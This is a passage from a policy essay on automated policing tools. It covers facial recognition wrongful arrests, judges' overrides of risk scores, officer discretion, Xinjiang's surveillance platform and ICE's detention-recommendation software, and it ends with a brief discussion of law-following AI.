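We can't use the list to work out how often the check fails, because nobody knows how many wrong candidates detectives investigated and rejected. The published list would be the same whether they had accepted the software's match for 15 of 150 innocent candidates or 15 of 150,000. In the first case, the check would miss one mistake in ten, which is alarming when each one can mean months in jail. In the second, it would miss one in 10,000, which would be excellent.

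The number of wrongful arrests is almost certainly higher than 16. Osorio, whom Florida officers arrested in January 2025, isn't on the April list. Williams went to jail in 2021, but the ACLU didn't write to the police about her until 2026. Defendants may never learn that software proposed their names, because the warrant papers don't always mention it, and an ACLU lawyer has said that police sometimes intentionally avoid noting their use of AI. A list like this may grow partly because lawyers and journalists find old cases, so its growth alone doesn't show that the problem is getting worse.

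It is sometimes unclear whether a case belongs on the ACLU's list. Kylese Perryman is not on it, but perhaps he should be. Police in Minnesota arrested him at 19 over a carjacking and robberies in 2021. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) reports that it was unclear whether a detective or analysts using facial recognition software had identified him, and that his lawyers accused the authorities of being deliberately vague.

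The known cases are also unusual, because we mostly hear about people who could prove they were somewhere else. Police may not usually have such clear evidence to check. A man who lives three streets from the bank and was at home alone that afternoon would find it much harder to get the charges dropped, and he might accept a plea bargain.

### Judges who disagree with the score

The best evidence that people don't simply obey machines comes from courts. Some American judges receive a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial or how to sentence them. The score uses facts such as age and criminal history to estimate how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* (2026) and found that judges often override the recommendations. They conclude that the evidence does not suggest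 judges rely on them too much.

A randomised trial covering 1,891 cases tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that combines nine factors. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Judges' error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly between cases with the score and cases without it.

The 70% figure doesn't by itself show that judges deferred to the score. A judge's decision will often match the score anyway, because the judge can consider some of the same facts, such as a defendant's lack of a criminal record. To find out whether the score changed decisions, researchers need to compare these cases with ones where judges didn't see it.

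Laboratory studies also found that algorithmic advice had fairly small effects. In one that the review describes, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In another, Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave risk scores to only some participants. On average, those with the scores predicted more accurately than those without, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

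Overrides can do harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a sentencing study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac in which judges' departures from the algorithm's advice depended partly on race, with Black defendants tending to get longer sentences. This is consistent with selective adherence, in which judges trust a low score less when the defendant is Black, though the judges may also have known something relevant that the researchers couldn't see. In the same study, the recommendations' influence fell over time, whereas we would expect it to rise if people gradually stopped thinking for themselves.

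But Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that some of the 62 judges they studied did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges seemed to use extra details from the case file sensibly, and were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. Humans made the decisions in both groups, so knowing that a human decides isn't enough to know whether the overrides help.

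The review is limited because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi selected studies through targeted searches and their own knowledge of the field rather than a systematic procedure, and because nearly all of the good evidence concerns a few American tools. The trial also offers only weak support for advisory systems. The judges still made their own decisions, but the system didn't measurably help them make fewer mistakes.

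### Why officers may defer more than judges

The 16 wrongful arrests can't be compared directly with the trial's 1,891 cases, because journalists and lawyers found the arrests as a result of the check failing, while the trial counted every decision. Officers could reject bad outputs as often as judges do and still make enough errors to fill a list like the ACLU's. But there are reasons to expect officers to defer more than judges.

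A detective who rejects a facial recognition match may be left with a blurry picture and no suspect, while a judge who ignores a risk score still has a defendant to rule on. Because accepting the match moves the case forward, the detective has a reason to believe it regardless of how much they trust the technology.

A judge at a bail hearing also hears from a defence lawyer, who can argue that the score is wrong. Nobody speaks for a suspect while a detective is comparing photographs. Lipps and Williams got lawyers who could show that they had been elsewhere, but only after they were jailed.

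A risk score is also openly a guess about the future, and experienced judges have their own views about who is likely to turn up in court, whereas a facial recognition result gives a name. Zibolski's detectives treated that result as a fact about the thief, when it was about a card. A judge seems unlikely to make that mistake with "medium risk of missing a court date".

Officers on the street also have less time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that research on automation bias suggests workload affects how people respond to automated advice. An officer who gets an alert about a gun, as in the Baltimore crisp packet case, may have only seconds to decide, and someone could die if the officer ignores a real gun. Deferring to the alert could be reasonable given what the officer knows, even if it leads police to force an innocent teenager to his knees.

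Judges and officers differ less clearly in the blame they face, since a judge who releases a defendant against a high score will also be in trouble if the defendant kills someone. But the Woodburn officers had an arrest target to meet, while judges are independent by design and nobody can usually tell them how many people to jail in a week.

The human check is probably strongest where officers can easily find out that they are wrong, and weakest where several people handle a name before anyone meets the person. When an alert in London was false, officers could look at the person, ask for a name, and walk away without losing a case they had spent weeks on. Detectives seeking warrants for strangers in other states had far more time but fewer chances to discover a mistake.

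### Can the safeguard make things worse?

Police have had many warnings that a match is only a lead. The software companies attach disclaimers to their products, according to Lipps's complaint, and West Fargo had its policy. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida system, said in response to Dillon's lawsuit that results are never "matches" and that officers must investigate independently, and it called failures to do so "a people problem".

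Ben Green, who ran the laboratory experiment with Chen, has argued that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed tools. The sheriff's response suggests how this could happen. Suppose a county would never buy software that jails people on its own, because everyone can see it makes mistakes, but the purchase looks acceptable if an officer must verify each result. Nobody has tested whether the county's officers can find the mistakes with the time and information they have. If they can't, the rule has made the software easier to buy without making it safer, and each wrongful arrest looks like the fault of one careless detective.

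One objection is that this argument underestimates people's willingness to reject a system's advice. Judges often override risk scores, officers in London let wrongly flagged people go, and West Fargo's detectives did not charge Lipps. These examples are a fair answer to the claim that human checks are always a formality. But a police force that hasn't measured how its own officers respond to such advice can't assume they will do the same, since even two neighbouring departments with the same lead acted differently.

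Another reply, that removing the officer would be worse, is true where officers catch some of the false alerts, but the argument is about whether to use a tool at all. A police force can keep the human check without treating it as a reason to buy software that would otherwise be too inaccurate.

A rule that tells officers what evidence they need is more useful than one that only tells them to decide. Yu and Wessler report that, under a settlement in another wrongful arrest case, Detroit police may no longer request a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up, and that Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. The Detroit rule would probably have stopped the warrant for Dillon, but it's unclear whether it would have stopped the one for Williams, because her case had no line-up, only an old arrest and a detective's comparison of photographs.

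A rule could require police to have some evidence placing the suspect near the crime, other than the match and anyone's opinion of the photographs. It would probably have protected Dillon, Lipps and Williams. It would also leave some guilty people free for longer, when the match is right but detectives can find no such evidence.

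## What is lost when an officer's judgement is removed?

Most of the objections so far concern mistakes, which better software might reduce. Would it be wrong for an AI system to direct arrests even if it were more accurate than officers? In the imaginary town of Brill, a standing order requires officers to detain everyone the system flags. When officers relied on their own judgement, 20 in every 100 people they detained were innocent. Under the order, the figure is 5 in every 100, and officers detain no more people than before.

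Solove and Matsumi (2024) reject the argument that machines should take over because humans are flawed. They write that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not yet prepared to weigh and may never be. They also warn that algorithms rely too much on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. In Brill, the system is better than officers at telling whether a man is the robber. But officers also used to decide whether arresting him was right, and the fall from 20 to 5 doesn't measure that.

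### Letting someone catch the bus

Suppose Officer Hale is at the bus station when she gets a correct alert for a man on bail. A court has banned him from the town centre, which includes the bus station. He says he is changing buses on the way to see his daughter in hospital, and shows Hale a message from the ward. In Ashby, where the system only advises, she might watch him board the bus and take no further action, but in Brill she has to arrest him.

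Officers make choices like this all the time. Goldstein (1998), in *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process*, observes that legislatures write criminal laws as if they were commands to the police, but in practice officers have wide latitude in enforcing them. Their decisions not to enforce the law therefore largely determine how far enforcement reaches. Goldstein calls these decisions "low-visibility". An arrest produces paperwork and perhaps a court hearing, but when Hale lets the man board his bus, there may be no record for anyone to review.

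A shortage of officers also limits enforcement. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) cites the team's earlier experiment on a commuting route where police stationed at most two cars on a given day, and often none. A system that measured speed continuously could have given a typical driver more than 500 tickets in a one-hour trip. Legislators probably wrote such laws assuming that enforcement would take time and money, so police would save it for cases that deserved the effort. If a machine enforces the same law at almost no cost, the law becomes much harsher without anyone voting to change it.

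Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that anyone who automates one of these should keep some human involvement and inefficiency in the others. Brill does the opposite, because the software finds the man and decides what will happen to him, and Hale only makes the arrest.

Hale could also use her discretion to let the man go because they were at school together, or to arrest him because she dislikes his accent. CALI's *Chapter Three*, part of a criminal law textbook, warns that broad discretion and the power to act on suspicion create opportunities for racial bias. New York's officers seem to have stopped Black people on weaker evidence than they did white people. Hartzog and colleagues concede that automation can reduce biased enforcement by holding everyone to a more consistent standard.

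Sentencing gives some idea of what happens when officials gain discretion. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes how the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

Brill could try to keep the kindness without the prejudice by letting officers decline an arrest but never make one the system doesn't support. That would prevent some abuses, but leniency can also be unequal. Suppose the system correctly flags 100 white people and 100 Black people for the same minor breach, and Hale excuses 50 of the white people and 25 of the Black people. She arrests 50 white people and 75 Black people, even though the system treated everyone alike and every arrest was lawful.

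For some offences, it is better to put the leniency into the rules. A speed camera can ignore drivers who are slightly over the limit, which is fairer than leaving it to an officer's mood. This works because everyone knows in advance that people will drive slightly too fast. But nobody who wrote the rules for Brill's system thought of a man changing buses on his way to a hospital, and a longer list of exceptions would miss somebody else. Discretion therefore seems most valuable when the offence is minor and the circumstances vary widely. It matters much less when the man at the bus station is wanted for murder, since hardly anyone would want Hale to let him go out of sympathy.

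### A school where 98 of 100 students carry cocaine

The man on bail had at least broken a rule himself, but an alert can also rest on what is true of people similar to the suspect. *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (Berman, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that is known to be 80% accurate and predicts that a particular car is carrying drugs. US courts have consistently considered statistical evidence of this kind too general to justify a search when humans have produced it. They want what the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called "individualized evidence".

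It is hard to say what makes evidence specific to one person. In *Probable Cause Pluralism*, Crespo imagines a school with 100 students and a reliable anonymous survey of how many are carrying cocaine. Many people would object to searching everyone if the survey found that 20 were, but many of the same people might agree if it found that 98 were. The reasoning is the same in both cases, so Crespo concludes that people mostly object to the number of innocent students the school would search.

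He also points out that evidence we accept as individual is often statistical. If a drug dog is right 60% of the time when it barks, its bark only places a car in a group of which 60% contain drugs. Yet few people complain that the bark is too general, because the dog has singled out one car. Judged by accuracy, the survey of the school is far better evidence.

The philosophers David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher have identified a difference that Crespo's percentages don't measure. As Huq explains their view, some evidence is sensitive to the truth, meaning that it would probably have been different if the facts had been different. If Maya, one of the 98 students with cocaine, had left it at home, the survey would have found 97 students instead of 98, and the school would still have searched her. If the evidence had instead come from a teacher who saw her put a bag of it in her pocket,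 the teacher would have had nothing to report. The teacher may be wrong more often than the survey, but the teacher's report depends on what Maya does.

This affects deterrence, because Maya has less reason to leave the cocaine at home if the school will search her anyway. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's concern, so it can't explain why Maya herself has been wronged. Crespo doubts that the people whom police search know enough about the statistics to adjust their behaviour. He adds that even Enoch and Fisher don't think sensitivity alone can outweigh accuracy in legal policy.

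Huq's reply seems too hasty, because the two students who carried nothing also have a complaint. They could not have done anything to avoid the search. People have a strong interest in being able to stay out of police custody by obeying the law, and a system that is right 98% of the time can still take that ability away from people in the other 2% of cases.

However, this objection applies to certain kinds of evidence, which machines don't always use. Huq notes that a machine can use evidence about the individual and a human can use group statistics. A facial recognition match is fairly sensitive, because if another man had robbed the shop, the camera would have recorded another face. A risk score based on someone's age, address and brother's criminal record is not, because it would be just as high if the person had stayed at home all year. The Border Patrol's travel flags are somewhere in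 between. Alek Schott could have avoided his by not driving to the border, but he was entitled to drive there.

Huq sees no obvious objection to using group data for predictions, such as those used in bail decisions. But an arrest is normally an accusation that someone has already done something. A high score for future violence can be accurate without being evidence of any offence.

The number of people affected also changes whether a search seems acceptable. Crespo imagines a power company whose algorithm can tell that half of the homes in a building are growing marijuana, but not which half. Some people would let police search both flats in a two-flat building. Fewer would allow a search of all 400 flats in a large block, and fewer still a search of every home in Brooklyn, even though the chance of finding marijuana in any given home is 50% in each case. A system with access to state surveillance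 works at the scale of Brooklyn. If it were right about 98% of the people it flagged, it would send officers to 2 innocent people if it flagged 100, and to 2,000 if it flagged 100,000.

How much harm the police do to each innocent person also matters. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules by how well they are tailored to the individual, how uncertain they are, and how much harm they cause. A night in a cell, which can make someone lose their job, does far more harm than the minute a student spends emptying their pockets.

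### Grounds an officer can't state

Suppose Brill's system flags a woman for fraud after combining her toll records, her bank payments and the movements of two acquaintances. Hale's phone shows a photograph and an order to detain her. The woman asks why, and Hale doesn't know. The woman says she was at work on Tuesday, but Hale can't tell whether this helps, because she doesn't know what happened on Tuesday or whether the system has already taken the alibi into account.

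Brennan-Marquez (2017) argues in *Plausible Cause* that the American requirement of probable cause exists to prevent unexplained decisions, not to set a numerical standard. Police must be able to explain why the facts they observed suggest wrongdoing, so that a judge can scrutinise the explanation. He expects machines to become intelligent enough to match human experts, but he thinks judging takes prudence more than intelligence.

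The judge who later asks Hale about the arrest will learn little more than the woman did. Hale can swear only that she received an instruction on her phone to make it. If that isn't enough, she will be tempted to find another reason, such as the woman's nervous manner or a faulty brake light. The sheriff's deputies who stopped Schott could cite the traffic code, and the detective in the Kentucky case wrote that he had used "investigative tools". Ordering officers to act on grounds they can't state therefore encourages them to give reasons other than the real ones. It may also make them worse at their job. Sampson's *Should police AI have discretion?* lists deskilling among the risks, and Hale won't learn much from a wrongful arrest if she never knew what was supposed to justify it.

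Huq thinks people ask more of machines here than they do of the state in general. Officials often act without giving reasons, for instance when an appeal court declines to hear a case. He thinks a machine's decisions also have reasons behind them, supplied by the people who chose its goal and training data. Those reasons may be harder to rewrite afterwards than a court's. *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), a reply to Brennan-Marquez, accepts much of his account of probable cause but argues that his hypothetical device hides flaws in his reasoning about machines.

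The reasons Huq describes may explain why the designers thought toll records were useful, but they are too general to help the woman. She needs to know which journey made her a suspect, so that she can say who was driving. Software could identify that journey. The points rule for weapon stops in New York is simple enough for an officer to recite in the street. If the Border Patrol's system had printed its reason for flagging Schott, a judge could have seen how little an overnight trip to a border town proves. So Brennan-Marquez's argument is strong against opaque systems but fairly weak when a system gives specific reasons.

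Even a clear explanation does little good in Brill, though. If Hale reads it and sees that the system has confused the woman with her sister, the standing order still requires Hale to make the arrest. An explanation can protect a person before an arrest only if someone who reads it is free to refuse the arrest.

### Someone who could be in your place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, the people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. Their main example is the jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that the neighbour could one day sit on a jury and convict them. A machine can't be jailed, so it doesn't meet this condition, and better software wouldn't change that.

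In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that this is a reason to keep some human judgement even if machines become better in every measurable way. They believe that being able to imagine yourself in the other person's place makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a means to other ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve in another way. Perhaps the system could be run on police officers and the ministers who approved it, which would give them a personal interest in its mistakes. Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of receiving it is a poor basis for a right to a human decision.

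Both replies have some force, but the argument faces a bigger problem when applied to police than to juries. Jurors are ordinary citizens, whereas officers as a group are not in the same position as the people they arrest. Hale may well sympathise with the man going to the hospital, and that is a good reason to let her act on it, but the officers who detained farmworkers in Woodburn were never going to be deported themselves.

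### Is a better machine what people are owed?

Huq considers whether anyone should have a right to a human decision, using a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light when one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq argues against giving everyone access to a human reviewer, because reviewers also make mistakes. He imagines applicants, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, who persuade a reviewer to reverse the machine's correct rejection. People with money, education or confidence may be more likely to appeal, whether or not they are in the right. He also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate. If the machine has a flaw, he would rather fix it for everyone than correct the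 results of the few who complain.

Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. He says more work is needed on what such a system would have to do to respect due process, privacy and equality.

This seriously challenges the assumption that adding a person always helps. As in the bail research, an override can improve on the algorithm or make things worse. But Huq's proposal is less suitable for arrests than for housing, for two reasons. First, officials can still give Catherine Taylor the assistance they refused her, but they can't give anyone back a week in jail. Second, an officer who notices a mistake at the bus station can prevent the harm, while a fix to the training data might come months later.

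Huq also considers machines suitable for predictions that officials make in large numbers and have plenty of past data for, but unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. Matching a face to a photograph fits his description of what machines do well, but deciding whether to arrest a father on his way to a hospital doesn't. He allows that keeping people involved could be worthwhile where machines make a dangerous power easy to use, such as drones that kill. So although his article is a strong case against a general right to a human decision, it gives little support to Brill.

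### Whether people would think it fair

Brill's residents might object to the standing order even if it wrongly detained fewer of them. The psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleagues have found that people who feel officials listened to them and treated them fairly are more willing to obey the law afterwards. If this is right, a woman who can't get an answer from Hale may be less willing to help the police next time, even if the arrest was justified. But Huq notes that other researchers have recently challenged the evidence for this effect.

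When Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) studied how people perceive algorithmic decisions, some participants felt that "the very idea" of a system making an important decision from past data was unfair. Acting on such feelings can do harm. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to letting people choose where to dig, and they found far fewer. The residents' belief that the tool was unfair doesn't prove that it was, and some of them presumably kept drinking water from defective pipes that the tool would have found.

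People may sometimes prefer a machine. Huq mentions users of a therapy program who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that people claiming welfare might feel the same. This seems less likely to apply to an arrest, where an officer still puts on the handcuffs.

These examples concern pipes, therapy and decisions in general, so they are only indirect evidence about policing. Sampson, a former UK biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, describes a survey that asks thousands of citizens about police use of AI, including whether they worry that the police would blame the AI when something went wrong. He points out that a strong response might reflect people's views of the police as much as their views of the technology. To separate the two, researchers could describe the same arrest to everyone, telling some people that an officer had decided on it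 and others that a machine had.

### Who answers for the mistake

The worry about blame is reasonable. Suppose Brill's system identifies the wrong man, and Hale breaks his wrist while detaining him. She was following an order. Her chief relied on test results showing that the system was better than his officers. The supplier had warned that the system would sometimes be wrong, and the software can't be punished or feel ashamed. Someone has suffered a serious wrong, but everyone involved has a decent excuse, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

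In *Police use of AI*, written for the campaign group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) argues that both decisions and liability must rest with a human. One of her examples is West Midlands Police's 2025 decision to ban fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. The ban relied on false intelligence generated by Microsoft's Copilot, which officers hadn't checked properly. There is no real gap in responsibility in that case, because officers could have checked the information and were free to reject it.

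But insisting that a human is responsible can cause the opposite injustice, where whoever was closest to the mistake takes the blame. In Corran, officers decide under the written orders, but Hale has forty seconds to look at an alert and knows that her force suspended the last officer who let someone go. If she detains the wrong man, the force can cite those orders and say she should have used her judgement. The sheriff's office that runs Florida's facial recognition system similarly described failures to investigate matches as "a people problem". That is sometimes true, but it is unfair to officers who had neither the time nor the information to find the mistake.

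A government could close much of the gap by deciding in advance who is responsible for what. It could make the police force pay compensation for every wrongful detention, regardless of fault, and hold the chief personally responsible for the standing order. The man with the broken wrist still wouldn't get an explanation, but he would know whose decision to challenge. Responsibility is clearer when a system openly directs officers than when its directions are presented as advice. Brill's chief signed a public order, whereas Corran's chief can say that every arrest was the officer's own choice.

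## What could a government do with officers who follow a machine?

Abuse differs from error because the system finds exactly the people its controllers want. Suppose the mayor of Brill wants the leaders of a bus drivers' strike off the streets the night before an election. He has an official add a rule to the police software that treats frequent calls to the union's office as a sign of planned disorder. That evening Officer Hale's phone shows a face, a location and the usual order to detain. The face match and the phone records are correct, so better software would only make the mayor's plan more effective.

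### What the Xinjiang platform looked for

Xinjiang, in western China, is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million of them in "political education" camps. China defends the camps as vocational training centres, according to the Taipei Times (2020). Officials decide whom to investigate using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines personal records and flags people as suspicious. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, supplies the platform.

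Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that connects officials to the platform, and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, analyse its code. Officials use the app to record details as small as the colour of a person's car and their height to the centimetre, all tied to their national identity number. The platform also tracks the location of phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitors electricity use and petrol stations. It sends an official to investigate when it detects something it classes as abnormal, such as a person using a phone registered to somebody else, using an unusually large amount of electricity, or leaving their registered area without police permission. The app also lists 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, along with habits such as avoiding the front door.

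Most of these criteria mention neither religion nor ethnicity. Someone who read only the rule about electricity would not learn that the campaign targeted Muslims. Human Rights Watch had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so its analysis shows what the app instructed officials to look for, but not how the central system weighed that information.

Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses the "Aksu List", a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people from one part of Aksu prefecture who were held in the camps, with a reason for each detention. The platform had flagged one woman, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister. Others were listed for repeatedly switching off their phones, or simply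 for being "untrustworthy". Officials detained one man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. They gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10% of cases, but alleged no act of violence in any of these. About four in five of these people were on the list because of a relative.

The spreadsheet came from an anonymous source through Radio Free Asia. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as close relatives, and 14 of the 27 Chinese phone numbers led to WeChat accounts, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. This is fairly good evidence that the list is authentic. But because it lists only detainees, it can't show how many people the platform flagged but officials left alone.

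### One week in June 2017

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), a confidential document leaked in the China Cables, covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June. That week, the platform notified local officials of 24,412 suspicious people.

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
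|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Were "temporarily unable" to detain them | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

Officials therefore detained about two in three of the people the platform flagged. The totals have no category for people whom officials checked and cleared. Even if officials cleared all 419 people missing from the totals, that would be less than 2% of those flagged. Some of the bulletin's figures for individual prefectures don't add up, so small differences mean little, but no plausible correction would show that officials cleared many people.

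The bulletin doesn't treat the 5,508 as harmless either. It lists the obstacles officials met: some people had moved away or died, some were using someone else's papers, and public officials and students were "difficult to handle". It calls people who are hard to check "risks within risks" and tells the prefectures to overcome the difficulties. However, if a check on a public official found no problem, the official could clear the matter up with their employer and sign a guarantee.

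Officially, the platform only advised. The bulletin instructs officials to visit homes, ask questions and investigate thoroughly, then choose between criminal detention, "education and training", interrogation and surveillance. But officials were supposed to base that choice on the tags the platform had attached to each person, with more tags leading to harsher treatment. In a handwritten note, an official named Zhu Hailun also asks prefecture leaders to intensify the checks and report the results. Two-thirds of the people were detained and almost nobody was cleared, so the platform appears to have directed detentions in practice, although the totals don't show what happened in each home. Human Rights Watch found no sign that prosecutors or courts took part in the detentions on the Aksu List, even though China's constitution requires one or the other to approve every arrest.

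### The officials who faked their checks

In mid-2019 Human Rights Watch spoke to an official who had worked with the platform. The official said that at first, the police and the village committee took away anyone officials labelled suspicious after a visit. Then each area got an arrest quota, and officials began picking people up "randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours.

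Later, the official said, they rarely marked anyone as suspicious. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would go to the house and ask whether the person had been working in the fields and hadn't gone anywhere. Once the villager said yes, they recorded on the form that everything was fine. They could never have finished their checks if they had taken every one seriously. The official couldn't say whether they did this out of conscience or tiredness.

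This faking was a quiet refusal, and it presumably kept some people out of the camps. Officials could do it because the platform depended on what they typed after a visit. A system that sent them only to collect people would have removed that opportunity. The authorities had tried to prevent slack work by having the app score officials on their tasks and let superiors watch their performance. One interview can't establish how common the faking was. By the official's account, the arrests had continued from 2016 until mid-2018, so the faking came too late for a great many people.

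### How ICE's software stopped recommending release

Officials in Xinjiang knew they were filling camps. In the United States, ICE increased detention by changing its software, which was much harder to notice.

When ICE arrests someone it wants to deport, it can often either hold the person or release them while the case continues. In 2012 its parent department adopted the Risk Classification Assessment, a tool meant to curb detention by basing it on risk (Koulish and Evans, 2022). The tool combines database records with answers from an interview, and rates a person's danger to the public and likelihood of absconding as low, medium or high. It then makes a recommendation. An officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

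The tool could originally recommend release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. According to Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, ICE removed the bond recommendation in February 2015 and the release recommendation in June 2017. After that, the tool could not recommend release even for someone with the lowest rating on both scales.

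Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect of the second change by comparing people ICE arrested just before and just after 5 June 2017. The two groups were probably much alike, so the software likely caused any sharp break in decisions on that date. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. ICE had also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so it recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Officers overrode it only slightly more often than before. When they did choose release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

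For every 10,000 decisions, about 500 more people stayed in detention. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reports that ICE detains more than 350,000 people a year, so a change of a few percentage points can affect thousands of people.

ICE officers do not always follow the software's recommendations. Before the change, they overrode its recommendations to release well over half the time, but virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain. Hausman knows of no bail system in which judges defer so completely, and suggests this may be because officers lack independence from their superiors. The tool therefore did little to get officers to release people, which was its original purpose, and much more to get them to detain people. A central change seems to have the most effect when it pushes officers in a direction they or their bosses already favour.

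The department was also open about the policy behind the change. It said it had removed "release" to match an executive order against "catch and release", according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. Koulish and Evans found that New York officers had started departing from the tool's advice in February 2017, four months before the change. So the software didn't create the policy, though Hausman's result suggests that it greatly increased the policy's effect.

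ICE avoided issuing a written instruction to detain low-risk people. The Intercept (2020) reported that the way the tool reached its recommendations stayed secret for years. When lawyers sued over the practice in New York, the government replied that the lawyers could not point to any regulation, letter or memorandum that contained it. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants* describes a later memo in which ICE put a different detention policy in writing. That memo may be harsher than the software change, but it states a legal position that officers can read and lawyers can dispute.

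### Why refusal limits a ruler

A ruler who wants to jail 10,000 opponents needs other people to find, arrest and guard them. If enough of those people refuse, the plan fails. They can refuse openly, do the work badly (as the official in Xinjiang did) or tell outsiders (as whoever leaked the Aksu List did). A ruler who expects refusal may never give the order. This is a reason to keep people in police work regardless of how accurate they are.

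Officers often don't refuse abusive orders. Officials in Xinjiang, for example, detained more than 16,000 people in a week. Officers may also refuse good orders, such as one to arrest a colleague or a president who has lost an election and won't leave office. Refusal protects the public only if officers object to the abuse and are willing to risk refusing.

Officers' ability to refuse an arrest can still be worth keeping, even if they rarely use it, if it works in the worst cases. Officers who will detain a foreigner without asking many questions might hesitate to arrest the leader of the opposition. Officers would also far outnumber the people who can edit the software, so a ruler would have more people to persuade.

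### What an officer needs to know in order to refuse

Directing human officers by software weakens this check, because Hale can still refuse to detain someone but can't object to a plan she doesn't know about. In Brill, one official edits the rule, another loads the phone records, a camera finds the first striker, and Hale detains him. Nine colleagues each detain one of the others, among their usual arrests of shoplifters and people who have skipped bail. Perhaps three people know about the plan. Without the software, the mayor would have had to ask the chief to round up the strike leaders, and the chief would have had to tell the officers who they were looking for.

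Police have always divided up tasks, and a sergeant can also send an officer to an address without explaining why. Software makes it easier to hide the reason because the criteria can look neutral, as they did in Xinjiang, and because one change reaches every officer at once. An officer who already detains people on grounds she can't see has no reason to find the mayor's alert strange. The officers in Woodburn went to an apartment complex because of "intelligence", and at least some of them may not have known its source.

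Software can also make refusal riskier for Hale and less of a problem for the mayor. If Hale lets the striker go, the system can send the alert to the next officer within seconds and record that she declined it. Xinjiang's app already scored officials in a similar way.

However, neither the Xinjiang case nor the ICE case shows that software can trick unwilling officers. The officials in Xinjiang knew what they were doing, and ICE's officers preferred detention before the tool recommended it. We would learn more from a case in which officers followed alerts and then objected when they learned what the alerts were for.

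Concealment also has limits, because detainees talk. The first striker would tell Hale who he was, and by the tenth arrest the whole station would know. The mayor's method would therefore probably work best for an operation that ends before officers can compare notes, or for a policy like ICE's change, which was spread over many cases in which no single decision looked unusual.

Requiring officers to have corroboration and state their grounds before they detain anyone would restore much of the check. The rule is meant to catch false alerts, but it would also have exposed an abusive one, because Hale would have asked what the striker had done and found only that he had telephoned his union.

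### Software that refuses

If officers can't see the purpose of an order, perhaps the software could be built to refuse it. A system that refuses unlawful instructions, even from its operators, is known as law-following AI. Unlike Hale, who sees only one detention, it could compare all ten, and it wouldn't risk losing a job by refusing.

ICE's tool was a scoring formula that could not recognise an unlawful instruction. ICE could change the points for each factor, the severity rating of each offence, the thresholds for high and low risk, or the final recommendation. A system that could recognise an unlawful instruction would have to be far more capable, and whoever controlled it could still retrain or replace it unless another institution had to approve the change.

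Following the law is also a weaker protection where the law is bad. Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly, according to Human Rights Watch, that a system could follow it and still lock up peaceful people. A system that enforced China's constitution would have blocked detentions that no prosecutor or court had approved, probably including most of the camp detentions, but a government that ignores its constitution is unlikely to install software that enforces it.

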